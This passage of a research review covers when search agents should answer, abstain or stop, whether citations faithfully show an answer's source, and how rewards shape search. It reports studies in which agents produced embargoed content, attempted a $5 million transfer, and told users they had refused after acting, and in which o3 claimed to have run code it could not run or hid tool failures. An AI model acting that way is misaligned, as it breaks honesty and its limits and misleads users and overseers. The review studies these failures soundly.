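When the pages were insufficient, the leading models of the time still answered correctly in 35–62% of cases, sometimes because an incomplete page filled a gap in what they remembered. A system that always refused to answer in such cases would lose these right answers. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to decide when to abstain. This improved accuracy on the questions the models did answer by 2–10%.

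Pages that clearly state a wrong answer still count as sufficient under this definition, because a working system has no answer key to compare them with. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tests that situation by changing the answer in one passage to a plausible wrong one and placing it among four passages that don't contain an answer. Instructing small models to abstain didn't solve the problem. The models coped much better with passages that were merely unhelpful. Replacing two useful passages out of five with near misses only lowered accuracy on answered questions from 56.9% to 54.9%.

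*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares Qwen2.5-7B, over whole searches, with four agents that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning to search. Human experts annotated 190 runs as a reference standard. GPT-4.1-mini then labeled 28,493 runs, judging at each turn whether the evidence was clear and whether it was enough to answer the question.

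| Agent | Answered without ever having good evidence | Gave no answer despite good evidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.1% | 3.0% | 0.329 |
| The same, with worked examples | 51.1% | 2.4% | 0.317 |
| Trained to search | 35.3% | 8.5% | 0.309 |

Training greatly reduced premature answers, but it almost tripled the share of runs in which the agent had good evidence and still gave no answer. Calibration error, which here measures how far an agent departs from answering if and only if its evidence is good, barely improved.

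That rule may be too strict. The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time with good evidence and 8.4% without any, which seems to support the rule. But Shao and colleagues had removed every question that an agent could answer without searching, so the test excludes cases where a model is right to ignore poor results and answer from memory.

Their analysis of recovery fits the formula for failed searches quite well. Agents recovered from poor evidence fastest when they refined a query or followed up a lead, and repeating a query hardly helped.

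### Throwing away a right answer

A model can also abandon a correct answer it remembers because a search finds nothing, as Qwen3-8B did in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* On GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions that are hard to look up, giving the model tools lowered its accuracy from 44.9% to 39.9% (about ten questions). The paper attributes this drop to search results overriding correct knowledge. It gives examples of empty searches but doesn't count them, so they may account for only a small part of the drop.

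The model did much better when it reasoned about the task first and handed searches to helper models, scoring 58.6% on GPQA while its tool calls fell from 72 to 5. It scored 50.0% when it reasoned without tools.

An empty search should usually lower confidence in a remembered answer a little, because well-documented facts are easier both to remember and to find. Suppose a model has a 55% chance of remembering a fact correctly. If it is right, a search comes back empty 20% of the time, and if it is wrong, 40% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) After an empty search, the chance that it is right is

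0.55 × 0.2 / (0.55 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.4) = 0.38

If a right answer earns 20 cents and a wrong one loses 5, giving a remembered answer that has a 38% chance of being right is worth 0.38 × 20 − 0.62 × 5 = 4.5 cents on average. Reporting "insufficient information" earns nothing. The best response is to give the answer and say that it is uncertain and that the search didn't confirm it.

### Stopping before doing damage

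An agent that can book flights and move money can do more harm than a wrong answer, because some of its actions can't be undone. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents hold back when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The two tasks in a pair are almost identical, but one contains a single problem that makes it wrong to go ahead. In one pair, the agent has to confirm that a policy document is the approved 2024 version and write a briefing from it. In the task with the problem, the file gives the version as 2024, but the official register gives it as 2025.

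An agent passes a pair only if it completes the normal task and refuses or asks for clarification on the other, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs, and the average was 45.7%. Models completed 80.6% of the normal tasks but correctly refused or asked for clarification on only 59.1% of the others. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better on the tasks where it should hold back (79.0%) than on the normal ones (76.5%).

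Two of the eight kinds of problem are especially relevant to searching. In one, a tool the agent needs fails, and in the other, the tools work but return conflicting evidence. The table shows how often models held back, counting only pairs in which they completed the normal task.

| Model | Held back after a tool failure | Held back after conflicting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 27.7% |
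| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.2% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.9% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.3% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46.4% | 34.6% |
| Average of all 17 | 75.5% | 31.8% |

Each kind of problem has only 30 to 39 pairs and each model tried them once, so the individual figures are rough. But all 17 models did worse on conflicting evidence. This fits Xuan and colleagues' argument that search inflates confidence because, unlike faulty code, it rarely produces an error message. Agents are fairly good at noticing a failure when they get an explicit signal of it.

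Better detection would fix only part of this. When a problem came to light only during the task, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had seen evidence of it in a tool result. GPT-5.4, for example, noted that a document was marked confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content anyway. In 2.6% of the runs where agents should have held back, they took the action and then told the user they had refused. Three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

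Liu and colleagues also describe a concurrent study, *Agentic Abstention* (2026) by Luo and colleagues. It adapts existing tests of online shopping, command-line work and question answering to make some tasks impossible. The agent can tell from the request alone that some of these tasks are impossible, but in others it has to discover that an item or a prerequisite is missing. The study measures whether agents stop and how quickly.

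In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) generate tasks that lack a critical tool, and argue that agents could avoid a lot of wasted computation by recognizing impossible tasks early. In the small-agents experiment, Qwen3-8B called a video tool that didn't exist 15 times in a row, got nothing each time, and ran out of turns. When it reasoned first, it noticed that it had no such tool and found the line of dialogue it needed with a single web search.

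### What long searches look like when they go wrong

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined six agents on 830 hard questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators had marked which documents were relevant to each question and which of those were enough to work out the answer, so the researchers could see what each search contributed.

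| Agent | Right answers | Median searches | Answer-bearing documents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 33 | 52.0% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 30 | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 55.2% | 19 | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 21 | 75.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 22 | 78.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 14 | 78.7% |

Depending on the agent, 77.5% to 93.6% of searches returned no relevant document that the agent hadn't already seen. Agents found most of the useful documents early. Runs that ended in a wrong answer were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones, but their last useful document came only 0.6 to 6.7 searches later than in successful runs, so the rest of the extra searching found nothing useful.

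The agents may have been right to keep searching. In 48–64% of the unsuccessful runs, the agent never found a document containing the answer, and Liu, Zhu and colleagues call it rational to keep looking in that situation. The formula can support this view if each search has a small chance of success. With p = 0.8 and α = 0.05, twenty failures reduce the next search's chance of success only from 0.040 to 0.029, so if the first search was worth making, the twenty-first may be too. But this holds only if the agent keeps trying something new. Near-identical consecutive queries made up 5.0% of gpt-oss-120b's moves and at most 1.5% of the other agents'.

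Liu, Zhu and colleagues estimate that a simple cap on searches would preserve most of each agent's right answers, with 86–92% kept at a limit of 20 searches and 97% or more at a limit of 40. The estimate optimistically assumes that an agent forced to stop early would give the same answer it eventually gave.

A better rule would depend on why the agent was stuck. For five of the six agents, most errors came from never finding a document that contained the answer, so they need a different approach to the question when their searches stop returning new evidence. Kimi K2.6 had found such a document in 52.0% of its failures, and would have gained more from stopping to check what it had. To follow this rule, an agent has to judge whether it already has enough evidence, and agents often fail to act on that judgment.

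Two cases show how hard it can be for an agent to judge whether its search has failed. Kimi K2.6 spent 90 searches on a question about an article's author, trying one guess after another without settling on any. GLM 5.1 settled on an answer too soon when the correct one was the state bird of Idaho. It misread a clue about a neighboring country, decided that the place was in India, explained away the remaining clues and named a Himalayan bird.

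Unproductive searching also uses up an agent's context window, the limited amount of text it can work with at once. Search-result snippets made up 66–85% of the text in the agents' context windows. Tongyi DeepResearch ended 38% of its runs without an answer, mostly because it had run out of context.

When nobody knows the answer yet, an agent has even less to tell it when to stop. In the forecasting benchmark *TimeSeek*, where search helped overall but not everywhere, Kimi-k2 did worse with search at three of the five dates, and six of the ten models did worse with it on science and technology. Lee and colleagues also grouped Claude Opus 4.5's 750 forecasts by how often it had searched. (A skill of 0 means matching the market.)

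| Searches | Skill compared with the market | Share of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | −0.811 | 6% |
| 4 to 7 | +0.109 | 20% |
| 8 to 12 | +0.007 | 32% |
| 13 or more | −0.115 | 42% |

Claude's forecasts were best when it made four to seven searches, but it most often made 13 or more. The later searches didn't necessarily make the forecasts worse, because Claude chose how long to search and may have searched longest on the hardest questions. Lee and colleagues give the same warning. A fairer test would stop the model after a randomly chosen number of searches and score the forecast it gave then.

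### How small error rates add up

An unnoticed failure does more damage when later steps depend on it. Suppose a task has m steps, each step goes wrong with probability e, and the agent notices and repairs a share d of its errors. If errors are independent, the chance that every step ends up right is

(1 − e(1 − d))ᵐ

With an error rate of 5% per step, this gives:

| | Notices no errors | Notices half | Notices 90% |
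|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 60% | 78% | 95% |
| 50 steps | 8% | 28% | 78% |

On a 50-step task, an agent that catches 90% of its errors is about ten times as likely to finish with no errors left as an agent that catches none. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that every repair works and that the agent never changes something that was already right.

Long written answers have the same problem, because each claim is another chance to be wrong. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models 950 questions about law, medicine, research and programming, each with two follow-ups, and told them to cite sources. A judging system then looked up the cited sources and checked whether they supported the claims. Search cut Claude Opus 4.5's average rate of unsupported content from 60.0% to 30.2%, and GPT-5.2's, with reasoning, from 53.8% to 38.2%. But with search, Opus's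 rate rose from 25.7% to 29.0% on programming, and GPT-5.2's rose from 33.5% to 35.6% on law.

The questions about research papers show what search did and didn't fix.

| Model | Wrong or invented source, no search | Wrong or invented source, with search | Claim not supported by source, no search | Claim not supported by source, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 6.4% | 73.8% | 51.6% |
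| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 7.0% | 83.9% | 29.5% |

With search, the models nearly always cited a real source, but they still often attributed claims to it that weren't there. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is partly because many papers exist mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. A reader who checks only that the source exists would miss these errors.

Checking every claim is slow. Two postgraduates needed around 10 hours to check just over 120 claims from 10 answers. The automatic judge is much cheaper, but Fan and colleagues still limited it to 100 questions in each of three subjects and five claims per answer. The judge agreed with the human labels 88% of the time on whether a source supported a claim.

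Those 10 answers contained about 12 claims each. On the research questions, 29.6% of the claims from Opus with search were wrong. At that rate, if errors were independent, only 0.704¹² = 1.5% of 12-claim answers would be entirely correct. If each answer were instead either entirely right or entirely wrong, 70% would be correct. We can therefore infer very little from the average error rate alone about how many answers are entirely correct.

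Errors tend to cluster. In the HalluHard conversations, 3–20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers, because the model's earlier text is part of its input. Error rates generally rose from turn to turn on tasks that required citations, but fell on programming tasks, apparently because the follow-up questions became narrower. Assuming the same error rate at every step would be wrong for both kinds of task.

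Failed searches also cluster. With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, a single search fails 70% of the time. Four searches in a row fail 44% of the time, compared with 24% (0.7⁴) if failures were independent, because in 40% of cases there is nothing to find, so every search fails.

Because of this clustering, more long tasks finish without errors than the simple formula predicts. But clustering also makes backup checks less useful. An agent that misreads a clue will probably misread it again when it reviews its work, and an agent that checks a claim by repeating its original query will probably get the same misleading page.

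## Can models report where an answer came from?

Users can check an answer more easily if the model accurately reports where the answer came from. Models can misreport the source in at least three ways, and they can do each by mistake or dishonestly.

| Failure | Honest error if | Dishonest if |
|---|---|---|
| Answering from memory, then citing a page that agrees | The model can't tell which source supplied the answer | Its reasoning shows that it remembered the answer and wanted a page to cite |
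| Claiming a search or check that never happened | It writes what people usually write about checking, without consulting the record | Its reasoning shows that it ran no check |
| Leaving out that a tool was missing or failed | It overlooked the failure | Its reasoning mentions the failure and its reply doesn't |

A model can check the conversation to see whether it ran a search or received an error message. It has no such record of whether an answer came from its weights or from a page, so a false citation is the most likely of these failures to be an honest error.

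A reply that contradicts the model's own reasoning is good evidence of dishonesty. If the model tells the truth when someone asks directly, or when admitting a failure earns a reward, it had the information all along. Reasoning that mentions nothing suspicious is weaker evidence of honesty, because models don't write down everything that affects their answers.

### Citations that follow a few words

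*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the cited page supports the statement, and faithful if the page also helped cause the model to make it. Suppose a model says that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that says so. If the model already knew this and found a page that agreed, the citation is correct but unfaithful, or "post-rationalized", though the user would see the same text if it were faithful.

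The researchers tested whether citations follow the meaning of a page or just matching words:

1. The model answers a question from retrieved pages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a few words from a cited statement, such as "Emperor penguin", and add them to a different page.
3. The model answers again, and the researchers check whether it now cites the altered page for that statement.

The experiment used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to cite sources. The model cited the altered page in 12% of cases when the page was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

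Wallat and colleagues' test measures how often planted words can change a citation. It doesn't support their conclusion that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, because it doesn't measure how often ordinary citations are unfaithful or show that any of the answers came from memory. A model could take the answer from the right page and then choose the page number carelessly.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) gives an example that fits this explanation. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still there.

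When they planted words in relevant but uncited pages, the citation moved for 14.0% and 14.8% of statements on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9.1% on a third and 2.9% on a set based on web pages. These rates are far below 57%, partly because Wallat and colleagues left out runs in which the model didn't repeat the copied words. Including those runs would still leave a rate of at least 36%, so the models or the test materials must also explain some of the difference.

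Khan and Bhuyan also ran the test without planting anything. When they chose pages that the model had already cited for another statement, it cited the chosen page somewhere in its answer 79–90% of the time with the planted words and 100% of the time without them. The high rate with planted words therefore doesn't show that planting them led the model to cite the page.

They then tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding right answers. Two were about as easy to mislead as the original. The third, R-Search, was slightly easier to mislead on all four sets, for example 18.6% against 14.8% on one of them. There was no sign that rewarding right answers made citations more faithful, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven points, and the agents had to use five supplied passages instead of searching for themselves.

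### Changing the page or removing it

Researchers can test whether an answer came from a passage by changing the fact in the passage and asking again. Suppose the passage says a bridge opened in 1937, and the researchers change the year to 1911. If the model now answers 1911, it used the passage, and if it still answers 1937, it used its memory.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) did this with 800 questions and six open models in *Cited but Unused*. At first they changed only the body of each passage, so a model could still read the true year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". When they changed the titles as well, the share of answers that seemed to come from memory fell by roughly half. The table shows the corrected results for the four larger models.

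| Model | Answers from memory | Share of those with a citation | Share of answers from the passages with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The models cited a source about as often when they had answered from memory as when they had used the passages. A reader can therefore infer almost nothing from a citation alone about whether the model used the passages or its memory. This may be because a model chooses its citation without tracing how it produced the answer. *Cited but Unused* summarizes work on an 8-billion-parameter model in which shallow rules of thumb produced the citation in parallel with the answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes the faithfulness of citations as a critical, unverified assumption.

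Researchers can also remove the passages, but the results often conflict with those of the first test. Without passages, Qwen2.5-7B could still give the original value for 220 of 425 claims, which suggests it didn't need the passages. But for 191 of those 220, it switched to the false value when the passages contained one, which suggests it relied on them.

Both conclusions are reasonable. The model had the fact in memory and would also have followed the page if the page had contained a different answer. For these claims, which make up 45% of the total, there may be no single right answer to whether the fact came from memory or the page. A source report that has to name only one of them can't be entirely accurate in such cases.

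### When memory and a page disagree

Changing a fact also makes the two sources conflict, so the test partly measures which one the model favors. *ClashEval*, a 2024 benchmark by Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou, tested this with more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records. Six leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, replaced a correct answer with a false one from the retrieved text more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the false answer was further from the truth, and more often when they had assigned a lower probability to their own answer.

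The newer results fit both patterns. When Abbas and colleagues changed dates in the passages by 2 to 5 years, Qwen2.5-7B still answered from memory for 4.6% of claims. This rose to 8.2% for changes of 18 to 40 years and 16.3% for changes of 120 to 200 years. The model also answered from memory more often when it could give the original value without any passages (13.2%) than when it could not (2.9%).

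Some answers counted as "from memory" probably come from a model that read the passage and rejected it as implausible. Rejecting it is often sensible, but the model should then tell the user that the page gives a different date instead of citing the page as support.

Qwen2.5-14B often did report the conflict. From the published counts, we can work out how its 420 classifiable answers divide:

| Response to the altered passages | Answers | Share |
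|---|---|---|
| Gave the false value without objecting | 224 | 53% |
| Gave both values and objected to the source | 140 | 33% |
| Gave the original value from memory | 56 | 13% |

Giving both values and flagging the conflict is about the best source report a model could produce here. The 7-billion-parameter version did this only once, and Llama 3.1 8B five times. Abbas and colleagues describe this as a size threshold, but they tested only one model larger than 8 billion parameters.

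### Can a checker catch a false citation?

The usual way to check a citation is to have another model judge whether the page supports the claim. Abbas and colleagues argue that this can't detect post-rationalization, because a model answering from memory chooses a page that agrees with its answer. Their argument is a good one about ordinary use, where memory and the page usually agree.

Their experiment doesn't demonstrate it, though, because they had removed the true value from every passage. All 35 answers that Qwen2.5-7B gave from memory cited a passage that didn't contain the value given, so a careful checker would have caught every one. The classifier they used did about as well as guessing, with an AUROC of 0.53. The experiment therefore mainly shows that this kind of checker can miss a changed number.

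A different approach compares how likely the model is to write a value v with and without the passages:

rise = log p(v, given the question and passages) − log p(v, given the question alone)

Suppose the passages raise the probability of a date from 0.80 to 0.95. The natural log of the probability rises by only 0.17, which suggests that the model already knew the date. If the passages instead raise the probability from 0.02 to 0.95, the log rises by 3.9, which suggests that the model got the date from the passages.

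Averaged over the six models, this score separated answers from memory and answers from the passages with an AUROC of 0.77. But it reflects whether a model knew the fact more than which source it used. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best version of the score had an AUROC of 0.78 overall, but only 0.65 on facts that the model could give without the passages.

This is too inaccurate for most uses. If missing a false citation is c times as bad as wrongly flagging a sound one, a flag is worthwhile only when its chance of being right is above

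1 / (1 + c)

If a miss and a false flag are equally bad, flagging helps only when more than half of the flags are right, and the most accurate flags were right 45% of the time. If a miss is three times as bad, only more than 25% need to be right. With that weighting, flagging reduced the weighted error total by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, but by at most 7% for each of the other five models.

### Asking the model directly

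Few experiments directly ask a model whether it read an answer or remembered it. In *Context or Knowledge* (2026), Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues did this with four open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model read a one-sentence document, answered a question such as "What is the capital of France?" and then said whether its answer came from the document or its own knowledge.

| Document | Expected answer | Expected report |
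|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is Paris." | Paris | Document |
| "The capital of France is Tokyo." | Tokyo | Document |
| "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | Paris | Own knowledge |
| "Snow melted slowly on the hills." | Paris | Own knowledge |

The instructions were to use a relevant document even when it contradicted the model's stored knowledge. The answer and the report both matched expectations in 92–100% of runs, except for the smallest model with irrelevant facts. Its rate there was 81–82%, mostly because it sometimes refused to answer.

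This doesn't show that the models can identify which source they used. When the document says Paris, the model could have taken the answer from either source, but the researchers expected it to name the document. A model that reported only whether the document contained its answer would get a perfect score.

In a harder comparison, the researchers used the Tokyo document with two sets of instructions, one favoring the document and the other favoring memory. They did the same with an irrelevant document. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 gave all the expected answers and reports for 48% of facts, and Qwen3-8B did so for 78%. Some of the misses could be failures to follow the instructions rather than false reports.

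The study mainly aimed to find out how a model produces its report of where an answer came from. As a model reads and writes, it stores internal data about each token in a cache, which it uses when writing later tokens. Afendulev and colleagues edited this cache after the model answered but before they asked it about the source.

The first edit replaced the stored data for the document with data for a document about something else. A model that had read "Tokyo" and answered "Tokyo" could then quote the new document correctly, but it still reported that its answer came from the document. This edit never changed a report in any of the four models.

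Then they kept the same document but replaced the stored data for the question and answer with data from another run. In both runs the model had answered "Paris", once with a document that said so and once with an irrelevant one. The words of the question and answer were identical, but the report switched every time to match the run that supplied the data. The report therefore depends on something left over from producing the answer, not just on comparing the answer with the document afterwards.

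The researchers also found directions in this stored data that control the report. Pushing the data along these directions while the model was still answering changed which source it used. The model switched from the document to memory in 51–71% of cases, and from memory to the document in 73–85%, even though the instructions favored the source it switched away from.

*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) points out that steering can change an answer through a direction that the model doesn't normally use. Afendulev and colleagues partly address this for the reports by copying only as much of the signal as occurred naturally in the other run, which changed 98–100% of the reports. They didn't do the same for the choice of source. They also can't tell whether the signal means "I used the document" or "the document contained the answer".

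A model can also misattribute a piece of information when it is asked later who supplied it. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested six open models on word pairs in which either the user supplied the second word or the model had to invent it. When asked immediately who had supplied the second word, the models always identified their own words correctly. When asked after a whole block of word pairs, they correctly identified the source of 48% of their own words and 66% of the user's.

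Much of that gap arises because the models tend to attribute words to the user. Without feedback, they attributed 76% of the user's words to the user, but also 62% of their own. Their average accuracy was 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. Feedback removed the bias but left average accuracy at 57%.

This task differs from telling memory apart from a search result, but the same confusion could cause problems in a long conversation. For example, a model might guess a date early on and later treat it as something the user said. Neither study tested a commercial assistant with real web search, so we don't know how accurately such systems would answer the same question.

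### Searches and calculations that never happened

Claims about actions are easier to check than claims about memory, because a log records which tools the model used. In April 2025 the nonprofit research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, by Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues. They found that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, often claimed to have run Python code when it had no tool to do so. In one conversation it said it had run the code on a 2021 MacBook Pro and copied the results into its answer. When users questioned such claims, it often defended them or blamed a copying mistake.

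A model that says it ran code on its laptop may be repeating what people who write about code often say in the text it was trained on. There was no laptop, so the claim can't be a confused memory of a real event, but it isn't necessarily a deliberate lie either.

The Transluce researchers suggested two other causes. First, training that rewards right answers does little to train a model to report that it can't do something. Second, the software removes o3's private reasoning from the conversation after each reply. When a user then asks how o3 got an answer, the model can either report that the reasoning is gone or make up a plausible explanation. The cache experiments fit the second cause, because they show that a source report can depend on information left over from answering.

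Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, tested whether training a model to reason makes it invent tool use more often. They wrote requests that each need one of 296 tools, such as asking for the current time in Park Forest Village. The model had either no tools or one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. It failed if it invented a tool or tried to use the irrelevant one.

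| Model | Failed with no tools | Failed with an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Trained to use tools without reasoning first | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Trained to reason, then use tools | 90.2% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

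Yin and colleagues argue that reasoning was the main cause of the jump to 90.2%, since the two training methods were otherwise the same. But the model that reasoned also improved much more on the tool tasks. Its score rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the other version reached only 0.28. It may have invented more tools because it had learned a stronger habit of using tools.

That can't be the whole explanation, because invented tool use also rose when the researchers trained the model on school mathematics without tools. But the effect isn't inevitable. When Qwen3 had no tools, turning reasoning on added only 4 failures out of 296 for the smaller model and 11 for the larger one.

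A log shows that a tool ran, but not whether the model had a good reason to use it. OpenAI found GPT-5.1 Thinking using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations, and classed this behavior as deceptive. The company's safety report for GPT-5.4 Thinking includes a test for it.

### Broken tools and missing files

When a tool fails, the model usually receives an error message, so it has the information it needs to tell the user about the failure. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for that model, describes tests in which the company disabled tools or removed something the task required. The table shows how often the reply was deceptive.

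| Test | o3 | GPT-5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% |
| Question about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Coding task with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |

OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting it couldn't complete them. The training included broken tools, missing images and obstructed coding tasks, so the model may be less honest in unfamiliar situations than it was in the tests.

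Results from more ordinary use also improved, though by less. OpenAI had a monitor read the models' private reasoning in conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. About one flag in five was wrong on OpenAI's test data, and the share of wrong flags could be higher in real conversations if deception is rarer there.

OpenAI counts a reply as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. This definition doesn't require intent to mislead, so the percentages include both lies and honest mistakes. Reading the reasoning helps to separate them. If a model writes in its reasoning that the browser returned an error and then tells the user what it "found", it can't have just missed the error.

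Newer safety reports still include this kind of test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers deception in coding and a broken search tool, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception" (a blocker is an obstacle that stops the work).

Progress hasn't been steady. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

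If instructions alone can get a model to report a missing file, the model must often have been able to notice that the file was missing. Many of the omissions therefore look like failures to report a known problem, not failures of self-knowledge. They could still be innocent, since a model might assume the user doesn't need to know about the missing file.

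## Can models be trained to make better search decisions?

Many search agents learn to search by reinforcement learning, often starting from the recipe in *Search-R1* (2025). The model alternates between reasoning and searching until it answers. It is rewarded only for the final answer, with 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. Two models trained this way scored 41% and 20% higher, in relative terms, than with standard retrieval methods.

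Training compares several attempts at each question and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. As with the code calls described earlier, the reward is no higher for a right answer reached without an extra search. Attempts that use search do better on harder questions, and the model can learn to search on questions that don't need it too. In *ADASEARCH*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a published Search-R1 model with 7 billion parameters. It searched for every question, although it could answer 27.6% of them from memory.

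The same kind of reward can also teach a model not to search. In *CoBRA*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen3-4B for right answers, and it stopped searching altogether. It got 28% of questions right, while a version of the same model that always searched got 49%. This is probably because training can only compare the attempts the model makes, so if no attempt at a question includes a search, the comparison can't show that searching would have helped.

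### Charging for each search

The simplest correction is to take something off the reward for every search. Lin and colleagues tested this version:

reward = 1 − λ × (number of searches) for a right answer, and 0 for a wrong one

Here λ is the price of a search divided by the value of a right answer. They set it to 0.05, which matches the earlier example of a 1-cent search and a 20-cent answer. Zeng and colleagues used the same figure in their remedy for unnecessary code calls.

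A wrong answer earns 0 under this formula however many searches came before it, so searching on hopeless questions is free. Zou and colleagues charge for searches either way:

utility = correctness − λ × (number of searches)

With this version, n searches beat memory on average when s − k > λn, which is the decision rule from the start of this report.

A high price makes guessing the best policy. Take an invented question that the model gets right 30% of the time from memory and 60% of the time after three searches. Under the first formula, the average rewards are:

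| λ | Answer from memory | Search three times | What pays best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.51 | Search |
| 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.33 | Search |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.15 | Guess |

In the last row, the model does best by giving an answer that is wrong 70% of the time. It won't abstain either, because "I don't know" gets no reward.

In Lin and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-3B, the model often guessed even when the penalty for searching, λ, was low. At λ = 0.05, almost two thirds of the answers it gave without searching were wrong. When asked which designer is famous for red-soled shoes, it answered Alexander McQueen without searching (the correct answer is Christian Louboutin). Raising λ to 0.25 cut searches from 0.77 to 0.67 per question and accuracy from 33.2% to 32.1%.

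Other reward designs have run into the same difficulty. *MMSearch-R1* (2025), which trains models to answer questions about images, reduces the reward for a right answer if the model searched at all. When *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) tried a 10% reduction like this, the model searched too little on hard questions. When it rewarded intermediate steps instead, the model searched almost every time. *SAAS* (2026) therefore penalizes searches only when the model could have answered from memory or searched more times than the minimum that led to a right answer. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adds abstention to the reward and adjusts a penalty when the model starts refusing too often.

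### Judging first, answering second

Lin and colleagues object to penalizing models based on the number of search calls they make. Developers have to tune the penalties by trial and error. A model can lower its count by skipping searches it needs, and the count doesn't distinguish those from searches it was right to skip. The decision also stays hidden, so when a model skips a search and gets the answer wrong, a user can't tell whether it was overconfident or misread the question.

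Their own method, AdaSearch, never puts a price on a search. It trains the decision separately from the answering:

1. The model practices each question under two sets of instructions, one that allows only memory and one that allows searching. A right answer earns 1 in both.
2. The trained model then answers each question several times from memory. If at least half of its answers are right, the question gets the label "yes", and otherwise "no".
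3. The model learns to reason about whether it knows enough and to end with "yes" or "no". It earns 1 for matching the label.

In use, the model makes this judgment first. The software then gives it the question again with the matching instructions.

Lin and colleagues score the decisions with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of correct answers among the questions the model answered without searching. Recall is the share it didn't search for among the questions it could answer from memory.

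F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This score doesn't count correct decisions to search. The 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model scores 0, although searching was the right decision for the 72.4% of questions that it couldn't answer from memory. The published scores for models that never search are too low. Such a model has a recall of 1, so one with 27.6% accuracy should score 43.3%, but the paper reports 27.6%. The first row below uses corrected values. The figures are averages over seven sets of questions.

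| Training | Qwen2.5-3B: right answers | F1 | Searches per question | Llama 3.2 3B: right answers | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without search | 23.1% | 36% | 0 | 29.6% | 44% |
| Search-R1 | 38.1% | 0.1% | 1.64 | 40.7% | 2.1% |
| Cost per search | 33.2% | 47.3% | 0.77 | 36.2% | 53.4% |
| Bonus for a correct search decision | 34.1% | 51.3% | 1.00 | 36.6% | 55.8% |
| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 54.0% | 1.08 | 39.0% | 60.6% |

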